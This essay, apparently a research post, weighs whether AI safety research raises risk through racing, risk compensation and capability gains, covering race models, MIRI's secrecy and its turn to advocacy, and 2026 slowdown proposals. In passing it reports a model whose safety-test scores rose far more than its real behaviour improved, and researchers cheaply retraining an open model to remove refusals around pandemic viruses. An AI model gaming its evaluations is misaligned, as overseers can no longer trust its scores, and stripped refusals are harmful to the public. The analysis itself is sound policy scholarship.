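With very little safety work, the AI is too dangerous to release and everybody survives. Once it is worth releasing, more safety work lowers the chance of survival towards 37%. The last column is more realistic, because a company can profitably use only so much capability at any given time. After the company reaches that limit, further safety work makes people safer.

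Early improvements in aeroplane safety similarly led to more flying and more accidents, though later ones made each flight far safer. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would board one and there would be fewer crashes. According to the essay, added risk-taking will probably offset only part of a safety gain in most cases, partly because people take time to react.

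### What a race adds

A company with rivals also has to worry about losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

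A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

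*s* = *μ* / (*n* × enmity)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety.

The model's formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
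|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when skimping on safety will help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can prioritise safety only in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic's lead in November 2026 lasted about a week. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. In such a race, with *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

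A safety organisation that starts its own company therefore adds another dangerous project, as in the *N* + 1 objection, and also leads its rivals to take fewer precautions. It may also do harm by revealing how capable each company's models are. But better safety methods reduce the risk in this model. If researchers halve the performance that each precaution sacrifices, this has the same effect on the race as doubling *μ*. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the risk falls from 60% to 20%.

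### When a safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which better safety knowledge can make things worse. Two rival states compete to be first to deploy a powerful technology, such as a new AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in every period. At level 3, it can win without danger. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that both states would consider worse than losing.

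Let *f* be the chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues prove that for two states tied at level 2, there is a threshold *t* such that

- if *f* is below *t*, the total risk of disaster rises with *f*;
- if *f* is at or above *t*, the total risk is constant, and lower than it is just below the threshold.

The proof requires the weaker version to be safe enough, and its chance of failing harmlessly to be neither too high nor too low. It also assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium. Both states deploy the weaker version when *f* is above the threshold and the powerful one when it is below. A safety advance that moves *f* from above the threshold to below it therefore raises the total risk, unless it makes the powerful version so safe that the total risk falls below its old constant level.

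The jump can be large. Solving the model for tied states, with the parameter values from the paper's charts, gives a threshold of about 21% when enmity is 0.3 and about 34% when it is 0.6.

| Risk *f* of the most powerful version | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 22% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

At the lower enmity, reducing *f* from 22% to 20% more than doubles the total risk. Researchers would have to get *f* below about 8.3% to bring the total risk under its original level. At the higher enmity, the same reduction from 22% to 20% lowers the total risk, because both states were going to deploy the powerful version anyway.

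Stafford and colleagues also found that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if it hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with its weaker technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. People in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe choice. But players who chose unsafe development endangered only themselves.

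### Whether developers are holding back

A developer that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to better safety by going faster, so risk compensation occurs only when developers have been holding back. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a related model, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built with two colleagues. When companies care little about safety, they operate at a "performance boundary", where extra performance is prohibitively expensive, and any safety improvement lowers the risk. When they are somewhat careful, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a small improvement. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful to reckless companies, provided that they adopt it.

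A safety improvement can also raise the total risk in that model, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". That is a reason for caution about the table above, where the total risk jumps partly because the states have only a few options.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI companies were showing any meaningful restraint. If companies go at full speed regardless, the commenter argued, they have no restraint to relax in response to safety work, so the work is simply good. The essay's author agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought this might well change. Reports of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that it had changed somewhat by late 2026. A partial fix for those models could lead a company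 to release them when it otherwise wouldn't have. If the company was going to release them anyway, the fix would still be worth having.

The commenter also pointed out that much safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. When they disagree, the most optimistic developer is likely to go ahead first. Research that shows a system to be more dangerous than its makers thought should make them more cautious, so the usual argument about risk compensation doesn't apply to it.

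*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly compares the benefits of safety work with those of slowing down. It places three rival companies in Gan's earlier scenario of an 18-month sprint with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each company wants to arrive first and ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. If they followed a common rule, chosen to serve their joint interests, on how much computing power to devote to capability research, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If every company instead raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, and the race continues, the risk falls to 53.6%.

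In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the same 75% risk falls to 51% when customers pay for extra safety research and every capability still arrives on its original date. Both papers assume figures for how well safety research works. The extra research doesn't increase the risk in either paper, but few people would accept the risk that remains.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the audits can reduce the danger but do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

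### Failing later and worse

Safety measures might also do harm without any reaction from developers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. Chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

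1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. If we adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle, because anyone who finds its conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false.

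An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Third, even if AI's ability to protect people keeps pace with its ability to harm them, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect a failure at some point, but weaker reasons to think one is certain.

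Certainty matters less than it seems, though. Suppose a safety measure prevents an early failure that would have killed 100,000 people. That failure might have frightened the world into being more careful, and so reduced the chance that AI later kills all eight billion of us. A reduction of only about 0.001 percentage points would save more lives on average than the failure took. But if the measure also teaches researchers something that makes later systems safer, it could easily reduce the chance by more than that. The argument therefore depends on whether the early failure or the work that prevented it would do more to prevent the final disaster.

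Cappelen and colleagues consider a case where an early failure does nothing to prevent later ones. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack to succeed will be much bigger, but you should obviously save it anyway. They accept this but doubt that AI is similar. An early AI failure might put people on their guard, as an attack on the village might warn the town. An AI that seems safe might also attract investment and bring the catastrophe forward.

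Recent experience gives their argument limited support. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI's researchers to spend more time on safety, but the company had a more powerful model on the market by November. Nobody died in the break-in, and a real disaster might produce a much stronger reaction. Even so, letting disasters happen in the hope of such a reaction is a terrible gamble.

Cappelen and colleagues also discuss measures that limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Handles fixed to the rock face would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she fell. With handles, a higher fall is not necessarily worse, and they concede that measures like these could be a great idea.

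*Defending Alignment*, by Svarc, answers a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. *AI Survival Stories* lists four ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can detect and disable any AI that does have destructive goals. It raises objections to all four. Svarc defends only the third, alignment, but the defence also bears on whether an AI disaster is inevitable.

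The companion paper argues that AI systems will have goals that conflict with some people's goals. Svarc replies that nation-states also have such goals, and nobody infers from this alone that they will wipe out humanity. The paper also argues that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Svarc accepts that power is often useful but points out that we can't infer from this how much power an AI would want, or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more. To show that AI will destroy us, one would have to show that seeking power in ways that harm humanity is the best way to achieve a wide range of goals.

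Svarc considers the companion paper's evidence against current alignment methods thin. For example, the paper criticises RLHF using a list of AI failures, but half of them are older than RLHF. It also cites examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. Researchers designed many of these examples to produce the problem, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

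Svarc shows that the case against alignment is incomplete, but not that alignment will work. Even if alignment works, AI might still cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which is all the climbing argument's first premise requires.

### What people could do with an obedient AI

Alignment could be dangerous even if no AI ever disobeyed its makers. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it gives, whether humans or machines use that power. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be some cheap, easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Possible examples include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, so immune systems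 might not recognise them. An ASI could quickly discover recipes that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.

Some people would use weapons of mass destruction if they had them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen worries that artificial superintelligence would greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

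He accepts that alignment researchers reduce some risks, but argues that they also make ASI much easier to develop commercially. He says the market supplies this kind of safety because customers want products that behave well, but does much less to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. In his view, alignment researchers help bring ASI closer and make it harder for the institutions that protect people from such technologies to keep up.

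Nielsen doubts that we can rely on aligned AIs to refuse to help a doomsday cult, because people disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and armed forces and many open-source developers won't accept a model that holds knowledge back. Refusals are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that for a few hundred dollars they could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks it will always be easier to build an AI that simply tries to understand the world than one with complicated limits that people have to agree on.

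This answer is strong if one unrestricted superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, and weaker if aligned systems are more numerous or more powerful and can help people detect an attack or develop a vaccine in time. Much also depends on whom the AI obeys. A model aligned with its developer's intentions can refuse to help a cultist, but it won't refuse a developer who wants a weapon. An AI that cared about humanity for its own sake might refuse both, and might warn people away from a line of research before anyone built anything dangerous. Several scientists working towards mirror life did something similar when they publicly abandoned the research after recognising how dangerous it could be.

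Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people will control the dangerous technologies directly, for instance by screening orders for viral DNA, and will have ASI to help them. Societies have dealt with most new technologies this way, and he expects it to work well in the short term. But he doubts that institutions will keep up when a superintelligence makes discoveries much faster than people ever have.

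Even if he is right about misuse, alignment research may still lower the total risk. Suppose that without it there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI and, independently, a 5% chance that someone uses AI to cause an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 24%. If alignment research halves the first risk, it lowers the total unless it also raises the second above about 15.6%, more than three times its original level.

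How much the second risk rises depends on what companies would do with an AI they couldn't align. If they would build and sell it anyway, alignment research only makes the dangerous technologies arrive sooner, leaving people somewhat less time to prepare. If an unaligned AI would be too unreliable to sell and too frightening to use, the researchers who align it are responsible for much more of what people later do with it.

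## Secrecy, choice of topic and stopping

If an organisation accepts that its safety research may speed up AI, it can keep its results secret, choose topics that are less useful for capabilities, or stop doing the research. Each policy reduces the good the research might have done. MIRI has tried secrecy and stopping.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its researchers would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered a programme MIRI began the year before. Soares, who signed the announcement, hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the process of small corrections by which neural networks learn. He wanted something that people could understand and align from the start.

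Soares gave two examples of what a successful alignment theory might be like. In interval arithmetic, a computer works out an upper and lower bound for each answer, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so an alignment theory of that kind should be shared with everyone. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment theory of that kind might lead other people to more powerful AI five or ten years later. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight would lead to.

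MIRI also had more ordinary reasons for secrecy. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing outside. Explaining the work to outsiders also took time, and Soares thought the early results would be of little use to them. He compared these results to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. He also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, because it would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting.

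According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, thought this useful, if only because others could see what happened. In the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), one reader called secrecy very bad for building a field but sensible for an organisation that only wanted to make progress itself. A student planning a dissertation on related problems worried about spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that many of the people who would make breakthroughs were not yet researchers and would need published work to learn from.

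MIRI gave up its main effort two years later. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

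Outside critics might have helped Soares find out what was wrong, and sooner, but they had seen almost none of the work. They also couldn't learn much from its failure. Secrecy cost MIRI less in donations than it had feared. It reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, more than three times the yearly sum it was promised in 2017. MIRI had justified the secrecy by the danger that publishing would accelerate AI. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that this danger was less important if deep learning was already close to AGI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities. Deep learning has produced every leading system since, so publication would probably have accelerated AI very little.

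Soares accepted that useful findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI. Until then, a secret theory can affect the first system only if the theory's owners build that system or privately advise somebody who does. Secrecy therefore lowers both *q*, the chance that the theory decides the outcome, and *d*, the risk that acceleration adds, in the formula for Karnofsky's condition. The table uses the earlier illustration, in which the risk is 30% without the theory and 15% with it.

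| What the organisation does | *q* | *d* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0% | 0 | 30% |
| Publishes, and few developers use the theory | 5% | 2 points | 31.15% |
| Keeps the same theory secret | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 30.12% |
| Publishes, and many developers use the theory | 20% | 2 points | 28.6% |
| Keeps the same theory secret | 2% | 0.2 points | 29.90% |
| Privately advises a leading developer | 5% | 0.2 points | 29.44% |

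If secrecy reduces influence and acceleration by the same factor, it mostly makes the research's effect smaller, whether good or bad. Secrecy helps most when the organisation can avoid the acceleration without losing influence, as in the last row. But if Friendliness theory is mostly general knowledge about AGI, as Yudkowsky thought, a company that takes the private advice gets that knowledge too.

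### Publishing interpretability research

Soares wrote about secrecy again in 2023, in the essay *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability research but did not think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. If they came to understand AI well enough to advance capabilities significantly, he wanted them to share their findings only within a network of people from several organisations who had promised not to use the findings that way.

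The same month, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote a post called *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They thought the answer varied from case to case, depending on how much a finding helped alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended showing the riskier work to a few trusted people and organisations first and publishing the rest widely.

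This is a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to recognise the riskier work. The Stanford team that designed H3 started from Anthropic's published description of induction heads, so secrecy would have denied them that starting point. But a reviewer probably would not have predicted a new component for language models from a paper about how existing ones work. Withholding everything that might conceivably lead to such a component would mean withholding most of the field's findings, and university researchers and students rely on published findings much more than the large companies do.

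Secrecy also works differently inside a company that builds AI. If its interpretability team publishes nothing, the people training the company's next model can still use the findings to make it more capable, while outside safety researchers can't use them to make AI safer. Commercial motives for secrecy are also hard to separate from safety motives. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the details of the model's design and gave both competition and safety as reasons.

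### Choosing what to work on

An organisation can also avoid research that is likely to help capabilities. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described 29 research directions that might help humanity survive AI, and briefly discussed the possible harmful side effects of each. They did not exclude the directions that might do harm, because that would have left "a very empty document". They also warned more generally that a safety technique might work on present systems, give people a false sense of security, and then fail on more powerful systems.

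They hoped to change their profession's habit of not discussing harm. They quoted a group of computer scientists who had compared this silence to medical researchers writing only about the benefits of a treatment, and who wanted reviewers to demand that papers discuss drawbacks too. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to include a separate statement on the broader impact of their work, but it replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

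Listing possible harms takes little effort and gives critics something to challenge. But it doesn't establish which projects to drop, and Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided ranking theirs. A researcher can describe a serious side effect, feel they have acted responsibly, and then carry on as before.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed the stricter rule that people who work on existential risk should choose projects that advance general capabilities as little as possible, so that safety improves relative to capabilities. Their reason was partly that the rest of the field already improves general capabilities quickly without help from safety researchers. Their long list of these capabilities includes reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. They also wrote a questionnaire that asks how a project might bring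 on existential risks sooner and whether it improves safety only by making AI more capable. Both men later worked on *Safetywashing*.

Under this rule InstructGPT was a poor choice of safety project, since it was meant to make a model helpful and good at following instructions. Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers could hardly study the harder problems until they had tried a basic solution, shows a weakness in the rule. Suppose, as in the earlier test of safety gained against time lost, that other researchers produce two units of safety a year while the field produces five units of capabilities. A project that adds three units of safety and two of capabilities loses 0.8 units of safety through lost time, for a net gain of 2.2. The rule would favour a project that adds one unit of safety and nothing to capabilities, though its net gain is less than half as large.

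The rule may also select methods that nobody uses. Karnofsky's reckless developer would adopt RLHF to improve his product, but he has no such reason to adopt even a cheap method that only makes a model safer, unless a law or his customers require it. Keeping *d* small in this way can therefore make *q* small too.

In the rule's defence, nobody can measure safety precisely, and researchers who are free to weigh benefits against harms will usually be judging projects they already want to do. A strict rule would reject some good projects, but also many whose promised benefits would mostly not materialise. That is probably a good trade for a small non-profit whose work few developers would adopt anyway. A company's safety team can get its methods into a leading model within months, so it gives up much more by refusing every project that would also improve the product.

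### From research to public warning

In 2018 MIRI said it would focus only on research progress and leave outreach to others. It reversed this in 2023, and explained in 2024 that it now expected to prioritise policy and communications over research, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It thought its policy work was also very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

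OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and in a poll in late 2023 most of its researchers predicted AGI in under ten years. The public had also been more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was *Time* magazine's most-visited page for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summed up the change as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and growing, though relative, hope for agreements between governments.

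MIRI had come to believe that *q* in the formula was close to zero for any technical theory, including its own. If so, even a slight acceleration makes the research harmful on balance, and an organisation that wants to lower the risk has to do something else.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the choice, thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and wanted technical work that would help governments set safety standards and persuade decision-makers at AI companies. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence but would discourage people from technical research. The second part looks wrong so far, at least at the companies. OpenAI, for example, greatly increased the time its researchers spent on safety in 2026.

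*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* stated the aim of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AIs through training instead of designing them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They add that developers can correct a weak system that goes wrong, but might not survive the first failure of a superintelligent one. The "it" in the title is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. MIRI's research leaders estimate in *The Problem*, a shorter statement of its case from the same year, that the chance of extinction is above 90% without an aggressive response from governments.

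Soares had spent about a decade on the technical problem. *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with him in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes the book as the point where he gave up on solving it. He compares safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear weapons, so that their locations are known and monitored internationally. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop everyone else. He would still allow specialised AI, such as systems for cancer research or safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*.

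MIRI's governance researchers have drafted a treaty along similar lines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. The version published in July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Taken literally, that would include a good deal of research meant to improve safety. The researchers believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

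Public warnings about superintelligence can also encourage people to build it, and earlier warnings helped to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. That danger is smaller now, because the companies that might find the idea attractive already know about it. But a government official who believes that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful may decide to get it first. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* recounts that in September 2026 President Trump told a reporter that "whoever wins AI wins". He probably didn't get this view from MIRI, but MIRI has to compete with it when it warns about superintelligence.

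### Proposals to slow the whole field

If one company stops, its rivals can carry on, so by 2026 many people inside the companies wanted a way for everyone to slow down together. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The letter had 1,224 signatures by the time Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. By one rough count, so did about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

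They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) noted that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and were not asking for a slowdown yet. Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to its hope of using the time gained to develop "security measures", which he thought would be futile against a machine that could improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was too mild for the situation but thought a blunter one would have had fewer signatures.

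Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said his company had helped shape its language. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's 2025 claim that too many AI companies did not want to slow down, though a company gives up very little by endorsing a request for tools. If the companies would all prefer to go slowly together, Anthropic's presence at the front may speed up the others more than Karnofsky thought.

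Amodei asked for more in September, in an essay that called for an actual slowdown, and on 30 November he outlined legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* lists the main proposals:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
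- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period could slow development considerably. Suppose a company uses each model to help build the next, and each takes four months to produce. If the company makes no progress during a 60-day wait, each generation takes six months and it produces two models a year instead of three. With a 90-day wait, it produces about 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

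Anthropic has already adopted a milder version. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company must wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule, which makes sense if the purpose is to let safety catch up. But the exemption requires Anthropic to separate safety work from capabilities work, and InstructGPT shows that one project can easily be both.

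Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Greg Casar, a congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, answered that slowing down was not enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that good management can make the risks very small.

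OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal at the end of November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as a requirement that companies prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower number. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published its own figures and asked other companies to do the same.

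A company can easily calculate perplexity, which closely tracks a model's progress in the first stage of training. But RLHF made InstructGPT much more useful without making it better at predicting web pages. A limit on perplexity would not cover gains of that kind, including much of what reinforcement learning has since added to AI agents.

### Cartels and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, was unimpressed by the September essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his reply, in which he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission because they were the frontier. He also said they should stop pretending the government had to suspend competition law to let them "form a cartel".

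US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement on how fast to develop AI could look very much like that. Amodei wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions.

Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But his claim that two companies set the pace now looks wrong. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company slows down alone for longer than its lead, a competitor will overtake it.

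The other complaint is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can afford the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up can't. It also objects that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, belongs to a network of groups whose donors have invested in Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

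The point about cost is weak if the rules apply only to the most advanced models, since anyone who can afford to train one can afford an audit. The point about independence is stronger, because an evaluator should not depend on people who profit when a particular company passes. Assigning the job to several evaluators with different funders would answer much of that objection. Capture also becomes less plausible the more a rule restrains its sponsors, and a waiting period would restrain Anthropic at least as much as its rivals.

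Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Companies have a reason to be careful if they expect to pay for the damage their products cause. This works for ordinary harm, but no company can pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest against extinction, the outcome that MIRI and Amodei are most concerned about.

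### What a slowdown would change

Safety research can raise the risk through acceleration only if developers are free to use whatever it adds to capabilities. Suppose every company had to obey an enforced speed limit, and all of them could already go faster. A safety method that also improved capabilities would make it cheaper to reach the limit, but it wouldn't bring AGI forward. In the formula, *d* would fall to zero, so a theory that halved the risk would be worth having even if developers rarely used it. Researchers could publish freely and work on whatever helped safety most. Companies could also take precautions more easily, because rivals couldn't use the delay to get ahead, and researchers would have more years to finish Soares's long strands of theory.

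A limit that only some developers obeyed would do much less, since published methods would still speed up the rest. This is why the employees asked for an international effort, and why China's participation matters so much.

It also matters whether the wait ends after a set time or when safeguards improve. Amodei's waiting period would last a set number of days, though he would let a regulator extend it. Under OpenAI's proposal, better safeguards would allow a company to build the next, more powerful system, so safety research would bring AGI forward by design. That is acceptable if the safeguards are as good as they look. But when Anthropic trained a model on examples resembling its tests, the model's scores improved far more than its behaviour elsewhere. If models were approved for meeting safety thresholds, a method like that could get a dangerous one approved.

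A speed limit does not address Karnofsky's first claim, that a powerful agent built with great care would probably turn out as badly as any other. More time for testing would help only if tests can reveal the problem. The people who control an obedient AI could still misuse it. The delay would also expose humanity to other dangers for longer, though on most of the estimates above a few extra years would add little risk.

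Even a complete halt would leave a smaller version of the original problem. Scher and colleagues warn that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement they propose less effective. Inspectors can count chips, but a secret project would be much harder to detect if somebody discovered how to train a powerful system with a few hundred chips. A safety researcher who made that discovery during a halt would have the same reason for secrecy that MIRI had in 2018.
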